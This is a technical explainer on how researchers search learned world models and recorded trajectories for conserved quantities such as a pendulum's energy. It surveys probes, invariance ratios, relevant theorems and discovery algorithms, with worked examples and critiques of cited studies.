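# Searching learned world models for conserved quantities

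## What a world model is and what it means for a quantity to be conserved

A world model is a neural network trained to predict how its environment will change. An agent can use one to test a plan before acting on it, and engineers build them for robots, cars and game-playing programs. A conserved quantity is a number that stays the same as a system changes. The usual example is the total energy of a frictionless pendulum, which stays constant while the pendulum's angle and speed change. Physicists rely on conserved quantities because each one rules out most of the futures a system might otherwise have. This raises the question of whether a network that predicts pendulums well encodes something equivalent to energy, and whether a researcher could find it without knowing in advance to look for energy.

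(The conserved quantities of gradient descent, which Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, work out for current network designs, are functions of a network's weights that stay constant during training, and they are a different subject.)

### Inside a world model

The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module predicted future inputs from past inputs and actions. In most current versions, an encoder compresses an observation, such as a video frame, into a latent state, a vector of numbers that represents the situation at that moment. In the 2018 model by David Ha and Schmidhuber that made the approach popular, the encoder turned each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers. A transition function then maps the latent state,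 together with the agent's action if there is one, to the next latent state. An optional decoder turns latent states back into pictures. MuZero, a DeepMind system, reached superhuman play at Go and chess with a model that predicts rewards, values and moves but does not reconstruct the board.

One frame of a pendulum video shows the angle of the rod but not how fast or in which direction it is moving. The latent state therefore has to carry some memory of earlier frames. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, an agent whose latent state consists of a running memory and a summary of the present moment. At each step, the network first updates the memory from the previous latent state and action. If a new frame has arrived, the encoder then computes the summary from the frame and the memory. Otherwise, another small network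 predicts the summary from the memory alone.

A world model can follow real observations, or it can produce a rollout, which is a prediction of many steps made by feeding the model's own outputs back in. In rollouts shown by Hafner and colleagues, the model receives 5 images of a maze and the full list of actions, then predicts the next 45 frames without further images. While real frames keep coming, each one helps correct the latent state, so the transition only has to be right for a single step. In a rollout nothing corrects the state, so errors compound. Training may also leave parts of the model unprepared for rollouts. For instance, the base training objective in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) trains the decoder only on latent states at most one step from a real observation.

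A useful intermediate case is to apply the transition once, with no new frame, from each latent state along a real video. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) does this when searching a DreamerV3 model of a pendulum for an energy-like quantity. Applying the transition only once isolates its effect before errors accumulate.

What would a good transition look like? Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give a definition that is easy to picture. Start from some state of the world. You can let the world move one step and then encode the result, or you can encode first and let the transition do the moving. In what they call a faithful model, both routes arrive at the same latent state, and the latent state also retains everything about the true state. (They reserve the term "latent world model" for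 systems with an encoder and a transition of this kind, which leaves out video generators. Plenty of other people call those world models too.)

### The pendulum's energy

A conserved quantity, or invariant, is a function of the state that stays constant along each trajectory but differs between trajectories. The second condition excludes trivial functions, such as one that always equals 7, which are constant along every trajectory but can't distinguish one from another.

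Take a pendulum with a weight of mass m at the end of a light rod of length l. Let θ be its angle from hanging straight down, ω its angular velocity, and g the strength of gravity. Its energy is the energy of motion plus the energy of height:

E = ½ml²ω² + mgl(1 − cos θ)

A pendulum with a 1 kg weight on a 1 m rod, released from rest at 60° from vertical, starts with no kinetic energy and 9.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 4.9 joules of potential energy. By 30°, the potential energy has dropped to 1.3 joules, and the weight is moving at 2.7 radians per second, which gives it 3.6 joules of kinetic energy. At the bottom, all 4.9 joules are kinetic.

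To see that the total holds at every moment and not just at these three, take its rate of change:

dE/dt = ml²ω · (dω/dt) + mgl sin θ · ω

Without friction, gravity alone changes the angular velocity, at the rate dω/dt = −(g/l) sin θ. Substituting this into the first term gives −mgl sin θ · ω, which cancels the second term, so the energy stays constant.

Friction adds a term that opposes the motion, so that dω/dt = −(g/l) sin θ − γω, where γ measures how strong the friction is. The gravity terms cancel as before and one term survives:

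dE/dt = −ml²γω²

Rothman (2022), in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, derives this for small swings, and the algebra is the same for large ones. Since ω² is never negative, the energy can only fall. It falls fastest at the bottom of the swing, where the weight moves fastest, and stops falling for an instant at each turning point. A motor also breaks conservation, but it can either raise or lower the energy. This matters when the world model belongs to an agent that acts, because energy is an invariant of the pendulum left alone but stops being one as soon as the agent applies a force.

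### Phase space, level sets and the Hamiltonian

The pendulum's phase space is a plane with the angle along one axis and the angular velocity along the other. Each point is a complete state of the pendulum, and a swing traces out a curve. A level set is the set of all states at which a conserved quantity has one given value. For the pendulum above, the 4.9-joule level set is a closed loop around the resting point, and the pendulum's state moves around this loop repeatedly. Balancing the weight upright takes 19.6 joules. Above that energy, the pendulum goes over the top, and the level set consists of two wavy lines that never close, one for each direction of rotation.

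*A Sample Non-Linear System*, a University of Maryland course page, plots these curves and then adds a little friction to the simulated pendulum. From each of sixteen starting speeds, the pendulum moves to lower and lower level sets until it hangs still.

Friction changes the energy, and Bao gives a short argument that no other nontrivial continuous function of angle and velocity stays constant in its place. Suppose a continuous function stayed constant along every damped trajectory that settles at the same resting point. Its value on each trajectory would have to equal its value at the resting point, so it would have the same value everywhere and be a trivial invariant. A damped pendulum is therefore a good control. If a search procedure reports a nontrivial invariant for a network that has learned the damped motion correctly, something is wrong with the procedure.

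Physicists usually write all this in terms of the Hamiltonian, a function H(q, p) of a system's positions q and momenta p that generates the motion through two equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For the pendulum, q is the angle, p is ml²ω, and H is the energy E written in terms of q and p. Hamilton's equations keep H constant because its rate of change is (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero. Geometrically, the gradient of H points in the direction where H rises fastest, perpendicular to the level sets. Hamilton's equations rotate this direction by 90 degrees, so the motion runs along a level set. An ordinary neural network that outputs dq/dt and dp/dt directly, without going through a Hamiltonian, isn't guaranteed to conserve energy. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained such a network on a frictionless mass on a spring and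 added up its outputs over time to get a trajectory. The trajectory spiralled inward, as if the spring had friction.

Emmy Noether explained in 1918 where conserved quantities come from. Her theorem states, roughly, that whenever the laws governing a system stay the same under some continuous change, such as a shift in time or a rotation in space, there is a corresponding quantity that stays constant. A frictionless pendulum released tomorrow will swing exactly as it would today, and the quantity that goes with shifts in time is energy. (A damped pendulum also behaves the same tomorrow as today, and it loses energy anyway. The theorem is about systems with conservative forces, and friction isn't one.)

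### Four questions about one quantity

The claim that a world model "has learned energy" could mean any of four things, and a model can satisfy one without satisfying another.

They might mean that energy is decodable. A probe is a small model fitted to read a known quantity from a network's internal state. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) uses the simplest kind, a weighted sum of the internal numbers plus a constant, and calls a quantity decodable if the probe's output matches the true values on data left out of the fitting. It measures the match with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe accounts for, where 1 is a perfect match. Decodability doesn't prove that the network itself computes energy. Energy is a function of angle and angular velocity, so if the latent state retains those two, a flexible enough probe can compute energy from them.

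They might also mean that the transition preserves energy. If C is a candidate function of the latent state z, and T is the transition, the test is whether C(T(z)) stays close to C(z), first for one step and then over a long rollout. In a faithful model it would, because the latent state would determine the true energy, and moving it forward would give the same result as encoding the next true state, which has the same energy. But Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3 and two other current systems on three simple control tasks and found that none of them solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully, so preservation has to be measured rather than assumed. A probe can't measure whether the transition preserves energy. In one of their simulations, they took the exact simulator of a cart balancing a pole, kept the true state as the encoding, and added noise to the transition. The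 probes still scored a perfect R² of 1 while the rollouts and the control got worse.

The third possibility is that the model uses energy, meaning that changing its internal value for the energy changes its prediction accordingly. The pendulum is most misleading here, because its next angle and velocity follow from the current ones, and no step of that calculation requires the energy. A network that did the calculation perfectly would preserve energy without using it. Liao and Cao, who write "deployed" for "used", found a network much like this. A probe read the pendulum's energy from its internal state with an R² of 1.00, but the predicted next state hardly changed when they took the part of the internal state that the probe was reading and replaced it with the value from a different swing.

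Finally, someone might mean that the quantity inside the model matches the physical one, but it need not. A world model might be trained on pendulum clips filmed against walls of different colours. The wall's colour stays constant within each clip and differs between clips, so it meets the definition of an invariant as well as energy does, and a good model would preserve it. Even a search that finds energy may return its square or some other function of it, since any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved. The textbook quantity may not be exactly constant in the training data either. The simulator behind Bao's videos moves in small discrete time steps, so the textbook energy of its "frictionless" pendulum fluctuates by about 12 percent, though it doesn't drift over time. The simulator more closely conserves a nearby quantity, so a model that matched the textbook formula perfectly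 would get its training data wrong.

### Why search instead of probing

Probes take little compute and are well understood, but to fit one, a researcher has to choose the quantity in advance and supply its true value for a large set of latent states. That's easy for a simulated pendulum and much harder for a video of a factory floor, where no one may know which quantities matter. Researchers search for invariants mainly because the search needs no such labels. It takes trajectories of latent states and looks for any function that stays constant along each one and differs between them, so it could in principle reveal a quantity that nobody thought to look for. Bao's search used only the latent states and the model's own one-step transition. Bao used the angle, velocity and energy only afterwards, to score the result. That scoring is possible because the pendulum's conserved quantity is already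 known. A function recovered from a less familiar system would have no label, and somebody would still have to work out what it measures and whether it is only an incidental constant, such as the colour of the wall in each video.

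## What theory says a search can and cannot find

A search can only find conserved quantities that the network learned during training. One-step prediction gives little reason to expect any, since the network that Liao and Cao studied predicted a pendulum's next state without using energy. The better arguments for expecting them concern longer periods of time.

### The Telephone Theorem

*The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) starts from the party game in which people whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the version that the nth person hears. The mutual information between them measures how much someone can learn about M₀ from Mₙ. Each person hears only the previous whisper, so this number can't rise from one person to the next. It also can't fall below zero, so it levels off. Far enough down the line, each step passes on almost all the remaining information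 about M₀, and any other information about M₀ has already been lost.

If transmission is perfect, Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ carry exactly the same information about M₀, so someone guessing the original message would assign the same probabilities after hearing either one. Those probabilities are a function f of Mₙ alone and also a function g of Mₙ₊₁ alone. So f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, and this shared value holds all the surviving information. Wentworth calls the equality a deterministic constraint. In the game, the shared value might be the length of the message, if people garble the words but keep the same number of them.

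Wentworth's physical example is a box of gas, where the messages are snapshots of the molecules at successive times. Collisions amplify tiny uncertainties until the details of individual molecules are useless for long-range prediction. Energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same, so a long-range forecast can rely on them. Wentworth believes that most human abstractions are summaries of this kind. This is part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that many different minds and machines learn to use the same summaries of the world. If he is right, a world model trained for long-range prediction should contain the conserved quantities of its environment, and comparing adjacent time steps should be enough to find them.

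A frictionless pendulum shows how little the theorem guarantees by itself. The pendulum's motion is deterministic and reversible, so its exact state after a thousand swings determines its exact starting state. Since no information is lost, energy has no special status. It becomes special only when there is some imprecision. Wide swings take longer than narrow ones, so a small error in the estimated energy causes a small error in the estimated period. The resulting timing error grows with each swing until nobody can tell where in its swing the pendulum is, but the energy estimate remains as accurate as it was at the start.

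In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan gave a full proof of the theorem and then criticised what people had concluded from it. Their main objection is that the theorem describes an infinite limit, whereas useful abstractions work at finite distances. For example, the speed of a rotating gear matters to someone a few feet away but is irrelevant in another galaxy. At any finite distance, the constraints may hold only approximately.

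Wentworth himself had described such a case, in which someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a third, throws the third away, and repeats the process with each new piece. Every cut adds a small error, so no string exactly matches its parent. But the average length of each generation gets closer to the average of the one before, and the last generation still carries as much information about the original string's length as one noisy measurement would.

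Erik Jenner and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't limit the size of the surviving summary or divide the surviving information into separate quantities. For example, a gear's rotation speed and temperature both survive over moderate distances, but so does any combination of them, and the mathematics doesn't single out the two quantities an engineer would name.

Wentworth accepted most of this criticism. He agreed that the theory should deal with finite approximations, and said he had kept his proofs rough because he didn't yet know the right finite version. He later conceded that finding it was harder than he had expected. He also withdrew his suggestion that deterministic constraints imply a small summary. But he disagreed with the critics about the choice of variables. They had shown that two particles' positions can share information which disappears when the same system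 is described by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Wentworth answered that physics acts locally, so one way of dividing the world into variables is strongly preferred. That argument is less helpful inside a network, where the numbers in a latent state need not correspond to separate places.

### A training objective that constants satisfy

A more direct argument starts from how some world models learn. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, trains an encoder and a predictor together, so that the predictor can turn the encoding of one stretch of data into the encoding of a later stretch. It never reconstructs the data itself. Ruiz-Morales, Vanoost and colleagues (2025), in *Koopman Invariants as Drivers of Emergent Time-Series Clustering in Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, analyse an idealised version in which the predictor is a matrix M and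 the training loss is the average of

‖M f(x now) − f(x later)‖²

where f is the encoder. If every output of f stays constant along each trajectory, the predictor only has to copy its input, and the loss is zero. They prove that when the data come from a fixed number of regimes that never turn into one another, an encoder that reports the regime reaches this minimum.

They tested the idea on 18 kinds of artificial time series, including sine waves, square waves and random processes. When they grouped the trained encoder's outputs into 18 clusters, an average of 65 percent of a cluster's members came from a single kind of series. An autoencoder with the same encoder design, trained to reconstruct its input, reached 39 percent. When M started as an operation that simply copies its input, it stayed within about 2 percent of that operation after training. When M started at random, the loss fell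 just as low, but M ended up as a dense mixture of the encoder's outputs.

The objective permits invariants but doesn't require them. For example, the position and velocity of a mass on a frictionless spring a moment from now are fixed weighted sums of its current position and velocity, so an encoder that outputs just those two values, neither of which is invariant, also gets a loss of zero. An encoder that always outputs the same value gets zero loss too, which is why practical JEPAs need some way to stop their encodings from collapsing. The theorem also assumes a finite number of regimes, but a frictionless pendulum has a continuous range of energies.

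### Energy, its square and its cosine

The chain rule shows why a search may return the square of the energy in place of the energy. If C is conserved and F is any smooth function, then

dF(C)/dt = F′(C) · dC/dt = 0

If a search returned the square of the pendulum's energy, it would assign a value of 24 to a swing with 4.9 joules. Judged only by whether it stays constant, the square is as good an answer as the energy itself. The two have the same level sets, so they group the swings identically and differ only in the number given to each group. The cosine of the energy is also conserved, but it's a worse answer because it gives the same value to swings of 4.9 and 11.2 joules.

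Two pendulums swinging side by side without touching have two conserved energies, E₁ and E₂. Their sum, difference and product are also conserved. A search might return the sum and the difference, which together determine both energies but don't show that the world contains two separate objects. Wentworth's proof allows the same ambiguity because any invertible transformation of f works as well as f, as long as g changes with it. A search for "the energy" therefore needs a criterion besides constancy, such as having a short formula or adding up across separate objects.

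### Local invariants are everywhere

Any smooth system with n state variables has n − 1 independent conserved quantities near any state where it isn't at rest, which is a problem for a search that tries to count them. They can be constructed using a small surface with n − 1 dimensions, placed across the motion like a finishing line across a running track. Each nearby trajectory crosses the surface at one point, and n − 1 numbers specify that point. Assigning those numbers to every nearby state on the trajectory gives n − 1 quantities that stay constant along it and together distinguish it from other trajectories. This construction requires no physics and also works for damped and chaotic systems.

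An invariant therefore tells a researcher something about the system only if it extends smoothly over the whole state space and gives each state a single value. The two pendulums illustrate the difference. Each has an angle and a velocity, so n is 4 and there are three local invariants. Two of them are the energies. The third is about timing. For small swings, let φ₁ and φ₂ be the phases of the pendulums, meaning how far each has got through its cycle, measured as an angle. They grow at steady rates Ω₁ and Ω₂, and so

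Ω₂φ₁ − Ω₁φ₂

stays constant. But when the first pendulum completes a cycle, it is back in the same state with a phase that is larger by 2π, and the formula assigns that state a different value.

Whether the two pendulums have a third global invariant, besides their energies, depends on the ratio of their rates. If the second swings exactly twice as fast as the first, the cosine of φ₂ − 2φ₁ is a third invariant, because it stays constant during the motion and has the same value when either phase advances by a full cycle. If the ratio is irrational, the pair of phases eventually comes arbitrarily close to every possible combination. A continuous function that is constant along the motion must then have the same value at every combination, so it can depend only on the two energies. If the ratio is 2.001, the cosine takes a thousand swings of the slower pendulum to complete one cycle, so it would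 look conserved in a recording of twenty swings, and no one could count the invariants correctly from that recording.

Energy is generally the only global invariant of a double pendulum (two pendulums hinged end to end). A long chaotic trajectory covers so much of its energy level that false candidates vary noticeably along it. A short one covers only a small part, so a slowly changing function can look constant. Longer rollouts from a world model don't reliably solve this, because the model's errors grow exponentially, as small differences between starting states do in any chaotic system.

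### Friction, and transitions that behave like friction

Bao's argument that a damped pendulum has no nontrivial invariant depends on the function being continuous at the resting point. Away from that point, the local construction still applies, and for small swings the result can be written down. In suitable units, the state spirals inwards. Its distance r from rest shrinks in proportion to e^(−γt/2), where γ is the strength of the friction, while its phase φ grows at a steady rate Ω. In the expression

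cos(φ + (2Ω/γ) ln r)

the first term inside the brackets grows at the rate Ω and the second falls at the same rate, so the value never changes. It differs from one spiral to another and gives each state a single value. At the resting point it has no limit, because it oscillates faster and faster on the way there. For a 1 m pendulum with γ = 0.1 per second, it goes through about seven full cycles each time r halves. A search limited to fairly smooth functions would miss it, but a very flexible one might fit a piece of it if the data contained no nearly motionless pendulums.

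The argument also requires that there be only one resting point. A ball rolling with friction in a bowl with two dips ends up in the left or the right dip. The starting state determines which, so the final dip counts as an invariant, although it is discontinuous at the boundary between starting states that lead to the left dip and those that lead to the right.

All of this applies to a world model's transition, which is a dynamical system in its own right. The unconstrained network that Greydanus and colleagues trained on a frictionless spring produced trajectories that spiralled inwards. If a transition spirals all the way to a single resting point, then strictly speaking it has no nontrivial continuous invariant, however closely it tracks energy over one step. A search of a learned model therefore has to accept near-constancy and decide how near is near enough. (If one step changes a quantity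 by at most ε, then k steps change it by at most kε, which is a start but not a very comforting bound for a long rollout.)

The invariance ratio, a common measure of conservation, is a candidate's average variance within a trajectory divided by its total variance. It is 0 for a perfectly conserved quantity. The ratio depends heavily on the recordings. For example, take a set of lightly damped pendulums making small swings, with starting energies spread evenly between zero and some maximum. If the clips are short enough that each pendulum loses only about a tenth of its energy, the invariance ratio of energy is 0.003, and most people would call energy conserved. If clips of the same pendulums are ten times as long, the ratio is 0.25.

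The starting states and the length of the clips matter as much. If every clip begins with the same pendulum released from 60°, the energy is 4.9 joules in all of them, and the search will miss it because it doesn't vary between trajectories. If the clips are very short, each covers only a small arc of its level set, and a flexible function can assign different values to different arcs of the same loop. That function would look like an invariant in these clips, but a recording of a complete swing would show that it changes.

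### When latent states recover the world's variables

So far we have assumed that the state is given. A search inside a world model has only latent states, and it isn't obvious that these contain the right variables in a usable form. An identifiability theorem states conditions under which every network that reaches the training optimum recovers the true variables, up to a known ambiguity. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proved the first such theorem for JEPAs.

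LeJEPA is a version of the method with two training terms. An alignment term pulls together the encodings of related observations, such as two nearby frames of a video. Another term keeps the overall distribution of encodings Gaussian, a round cloud that is densest in the middle, and this prevents collapse. The theorem makes three assumptions about the world's variables:

- They are independent of one another, and each one's next value depends only on its own current value.
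- Their distribution doesn't change over time.
- Each step adds random noise whose size doesn't depend on the current value.

The main result also assumes that the variables are Gaussian and change according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where z holds the current variables, z′ the next ones, η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the alignment loss is as low as it can go exactly when the encoding is a rotation of the true variables, possibly with a reflection.

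The proof uses Hermite polynomials to split each encoder output into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts. From one moment to the next, the linear part has a correlation of ρ with itself, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Alignment loss falls as correlation rises, so any curvature in the encoding increases the loss, and the best encoding is linear. Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse, that among worlds that meet the three assumptions, only those with Gaussian variables give this guarantee.

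In simulations built to satisfy the assumptions, the encoder recovered up to 2,048 variables with an R² above 0.999. It did less well on a simulated robot arm with two joints. When the researchers drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process above, a linear fit between the true angles and the encoding reached an R² of 0.95. When they took the angles from recordings of a trained agent reaching for targets, the R² never exceeded 0.5. The two tests used the same arm and rendering and differed only in their data. The recordings broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one lowered the R².

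A search for invariants doesn't need to undo the leftover rotation, because a conserved function of the true variables can be rewritten as a conserved function of the rotated ones. For small swings, in suitable units, the pendulum's energy is just the squared distance from the centre of the round Gaussian cloud of encodings, which a rotation doesn't change. Separating the variables becomes useful afterwards, when someone tries to work out what the recovered function measures, since each latent number may be a mixture of several true variables. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) point out in *DSReg* that no test of the encodings' distribution can detect the rotation, because rotating a round Gaussian cloud gives the same cloud. They prove that one can undo the mixing by choosing the rotation in which the observations depend on the latent numbers as sparsely as possible, provided that no two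 variables affect exactly the same set of observed values and no accidental cancellations hide those effects.

### Why a frictionless pendulum falls outside the theorem

A frictionless pendulum can meet some of the conditions. For small swings, one can choose the starting states so that angle and velocity are independent and Gaussian, with distributions that stay the same over time. But it fails others, because its next angle depends on both its current angle and its velocity, and its motion has no noise.

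In the theorem's Gaussian world, every nonconstant function of the variables has a correlation of at most ρ < 1 with its own next value. A conserved quantity has a correlation of exactly 1, so the theorem's main guarantee covers only worlds in which nothing is conserved.

For the frictionless pendulum, the same objective would favour energy, assuming that each observation includes enough frames to show the velocity. At 20 frames per second, the angle of a 1 m pendulum has a correlation of about 0.988 with its value one frame later. A function of the energy, rescaled to have a Gaussian distribution, has a correlation of 1 and so a lower alignment loss. The optimum would no longer be a rotation of angle and velocity, and LeJEPA's objective would favour encoding energy over the variables needed to predict the motion. Adding a predictor, as world models for control do, removes this advantage,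 because the predictor can learn how angle and velocity change and bring their loss to zero too. Klindt and colleagues found that a predictor made almost no difference to recovery in their Gaussian simulations, but those simulations had no conserved quantity.

They advise collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk, which keeps the data close to the theorem's assumptions. An agent handling a pendulum would then push it at random, and each push changes the pendulum's energy.

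## Algorithms that find conserved quantities in recorded motion

Most algorithms that search for conserved quantities come from physics and usually start from a recording of a system's state over time. For a pendulum, the recording might be a table of angles and velocities. A world model's latent states form the same kind of table, except that nobody knows what the columns mean. The algorithms differ in what else they need, such as many separate trajectories or the equations of motion. They also differ in what they return, which can be the number of conserved quantities, a value for each trajectory or a formula.

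### Counting dimensions

A pendulum's phase space has two dimensions, but a frictionless swing traces out a one-dimensional loop because its energy stays constant. In general, if a state consists of N numbers and one long trajectory fills a surface with s dimensions, then N − s independent quantities stay constant along it. *AI Poincaré* (Liu and Tegmark, 2021) uses this subtraction to count conserved quantities from a single trajectory, without the equations of motion. The method assumes that the trajectory is ergodic, meaning that it eventually comes close to every state that its conserved quantities allow.

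Measuring s from a finite number of points is the difficult part. After rescaling the data to have the same spread in every direction, the algorithm repeats two steps. The "walk" step adds random noise of typical size L to a recorded state, which usually pushes it off the trajectory. In the "pull" step, a neural network trained to undo such noise moves the state back toward the trajectory. On a loop, the network can undo the part of the push that points away from the loop but not the part that points along it, because a state a little further along looks like any other recorded state. Many repetitions therefore produce a cloud of points that spreads along the surface but hardly away from it. Each direction in which the cloud has almost no variance counts as one conserved quantity. L has to be larger than the noise in the recording but small enough that the surface looks flat at that scale.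 In these tests, setting L to about a tenth of the data's spread worked.

Liu and Tegmark simulated a mass on a spring, a planet orbiting a star, a double pendulum, a charged particle in a magnetic trap, and three bodies attracting one another. The algorithm correctly counted 1, 3, 1, 1 and 6 conserved quantities, respectively, from each of 100 starting points per system. To find formulas for these quantities, they used AI Feynman, a symbolic regression program that searches for a short formula that fits the data. They fixed the scale by requiring a value of 1 on one trajectory and 2 on another. The program found only 10 of 13 formulas, four of which were simple averages giving the position and velocity of the three bodies' centre of mass. It missed the direction of the planet's orbit, the energy of the three bodies, and the energy of the double pendulum at large swings.

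The count describes one trajectory, which may not be typical of the system. When Liu and Tegmark released both arms of the double pendulum from about 65°, it moved in a repeating loop, and the count rose from 1 to 3. They reasonably present this as a way to discover periodic orbits, but someone with only that recording would think the system had three conservation laws. A single trajectory also can't show whether a quantity differs between trajectories, so, as Liu and Tegmark point out, a pixel that stays black throughout a video counts as conserved.

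Friction also makes the count unreliable, because the result depends on L. A damped pendulum's spiral is a one-dimensional curve, so the algorithm should report one conserved quantity if L is smaller than the gaps between the spiral's turns. If L is larger, the turns merge into a disc and the algorithm should report none.

### A ratio of two variances

A second family of methods uses several trajectories and looks for a function with a low invariance ratio. If the candidates are weighted sums of fixed features, there is an exact way to find the best one. Let φ(x) be the list of features of a state x, and let the candidate be C(x) = a · φ(x), where a is the list of weights. Then

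invariance ratio = (aᵀWa) / (aᵀSa)

where W is the average covariance matrix of the features within a trajectory, and S is their covariance matrix over all the data. The weights that minimise this ratio solve the generalized eigenvalue problem

Wa = λSa

with the smallest λ, and λ is the invariance ratio itself. Standard software solves this in one pass and ranks all the solutions from most to least conserved. Bao used it to search DreamerV3.

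A mass on a spring is simple enough to do by hand. In suitable units, its position is x = A cos t and its velocity is v = −A sin t, where A is the amplitude. Suppose the data consist of two trajectories, with amplitudes 1 and 2, each recorded over complete cycles, and the features are x² and v². They can be rewritten as

x² = A²(1 + cos 2t)/2 and v² = A²(1 − cos 2t)/2

Within a trajectory, each feature has a variance of A⁴/8. One feature rises by as much as the other falls, so their covariance is −A⁴/8. The average of A⁴ over the two trajectories is 8.5, so W has 1.0625 on its diagonal and −1.0625 off it. The mean of each feature is A²/2, which is 0.5 on the first trajectory and 2 on the second. Adding the variance of these means, 0.5625, to every entry of W gives S, which has 1.625 on its diagonal and −0.5 off it. The eigenvalue problem has two solutions, a = (1, 1) with λ = 0 and a = (1,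 −1) with λ = 1.

| Candidate | Variance within trajectories | Variance between trajectories | Invariance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.65 |
| x² + v² | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |
| x² − v² | 4.25 | 0 | 1 |

The best candidate, x² + v², is twice the energy, although the calculation made no reference to energy. The worst, x² − v², varies as much within a trajectory as across the whole dataset.

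Adding more features makes the search more powerful but less reliable. With x⁴, x²v² and v⁴ on the list, the square of x² + v² is also a candidate, and its ratio is also 0. Two trajectories are too few to separate x² + v² from its square. If q stands for x² + v², then q is 1 on the first trajectory and 4 on the second, so q² − 5q + 4 is zero on both. That combination doesn't vary within or between the trajectories, so its ratio is 0/0. A third amplitude would fix this case. Bao, who had 1,819 features and 52 trajectories, warns that an unrestricted fit of this size could push the ratio to zero by overfitting. Recomputing the ratio on trajectories left out of the fit would help check for this.

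### Networks trained for constancy

A neural network can take the place of the fixed features. Ha and Jeong (2021), in *Discovering conservation laws from trajectories via machine learning*, introduced ConservNet, a network F that takes a state and returns one number. Its training data come in groups that share the same value of the conserved quantity, such as the states along one trajectory. For each group, the loss is

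Var(F(x)) + |Q − Var(F(x + ε))|

where ε is random noise and Q is a constant, set to 1. The first term makes the output constant within the group. A constant output would satisfy it, so the second term requires the output to vary when noise pushes the states off the trajectory.

ConservNet recovered the invariants of three artificial systems, as well as those of a predator–prey model and a planetary orbit, from 2,000 simulated states (20 groups of 100, for example). Each network returns only one invariant. For the planet it returned angular momentum, and it found energy only when Ha and Jeong controlled the angular momentum in the data.

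ConservNet was also tried on a real double pendulum, using the first 654 states of an 8-second recording. On the rest of the recording, its output stayed flat for the real states and varied for the noisy ones. This is encouraging, but many functions are flat along a single curve in a four-dimensional space and vary off it. The evidence that the learned function resembles energy is a visual comparison between slices of it and the textbook formula. The real pendulum also had friction, so its energy wasn't strictly conserved.

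### A network that missed the energy

Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, report a result that looks damaging for this whole approach. They trained a network on simulated pendulums with a loss that penalised changes in its output from one time step to the next, and also penalised outputs that varied too little across starting states. The R² between the output and the true energy was 0.00056 for the pendulum, 0.0002 for a mass on a spring and 0.71 for a projectile. When they added a term that pulled the output towards the true energy of each starting state, R² for the pendulum rose to 0.997.

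Bukowski and colleagues correctly conclude that constancy alone doesn't determine the energy, because many other functions are also constant. A more specific weakness is that the loss compares only neighbouring time steps, 0.005 seconds apart, and almost nothing changes much in that time. The spring in their simulation completes a cycle in about two seconds. Its position isn't conserved, yet the average squared change in position from one step to the next is only 0.00025 of the position's variance, so position scores nearly as well as energy on this loss. The invariance ratio compares each state with the average over its whole trajectory, and over complete cycles it gives position the worst possible score, 1.

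The score has a weakness too, because R² here is the square of the Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line relates two quantities. Suppose the energies in the data are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the network returns (E − 1)². This output is perfectly conserved, but its R² with energy is zero because it falls over the first half of the range and rises over the second. Rank correlation would be 1 for any function that always rises with energy, but it would also miss this one. Bukowski and colleagues report only the Pearson R² for the network without the energy term, so their result doesn't show whether the network found a function of energy like this one or something that merely changes slowly. Computing the invariance ratio of the network's output would show which it found.

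The 0.997 is less impressive than it sounds. The extra term supplies the true energy, up to scale and offset, for the first state of every training trajectory, and the dataset could contain as many as 500,000 of them. A network could learn the energy from those labels by ordinary regression, without any help from constancy. (Each result also comes from a single training run.)

### Comparing whole trajectories

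Lu, Dangovski and Soljačić (2022), in *Discovering Conservation Laws using Optimal Transport and Manifold Learning*, treat each trajectory as a cloud of points, ignoring the order in which the system visited them, and measure how far apart the clouds are. They don't fit a function of the state. Their measure comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material as efficiently as possible. They find the way of moving one cloud onto another that minimizes the average squared distance the points move, and take the square root of that average as the distance between the clouds.

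For the two spring trajectories above, the clouds are circles of radius 1 and 2. The optimal plan moves every point straight outwards, so the distance between the clouds is 1. For any two springs of this kind, the distance is the difference between the radii, and each radius depends only on the energy.

A second algorithm, called a diffusion map, takes the table of distances between all pairs of trajectories and gives each trajectory a position on a map with few dimensions, keeping close neighbours together. Lu and colleagues worked out the result for the spring by hand. If the energies run from 0 to E₀, the first map coordinate is

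cos(π√(E/E₀))

which falls steadily from 1 to −1 as energy rises. The map therefore places the trajectories in order of energy, without giving a formula for it.

With 200 simulated pendulum swings, the first coordinate had a rank correlation with energy of 0.9997, and heavy measurement noise only lowered this to 0.998. The method also worked on a spring without velocity data. On a chemical pattern described by 100 numbers, it found the one quantity that stays constant in the long run, the pattern's position around a ring. But that position is an angle, so it appeared as a circle in the map, and the automatic count gave two conserved quantities instead of one.

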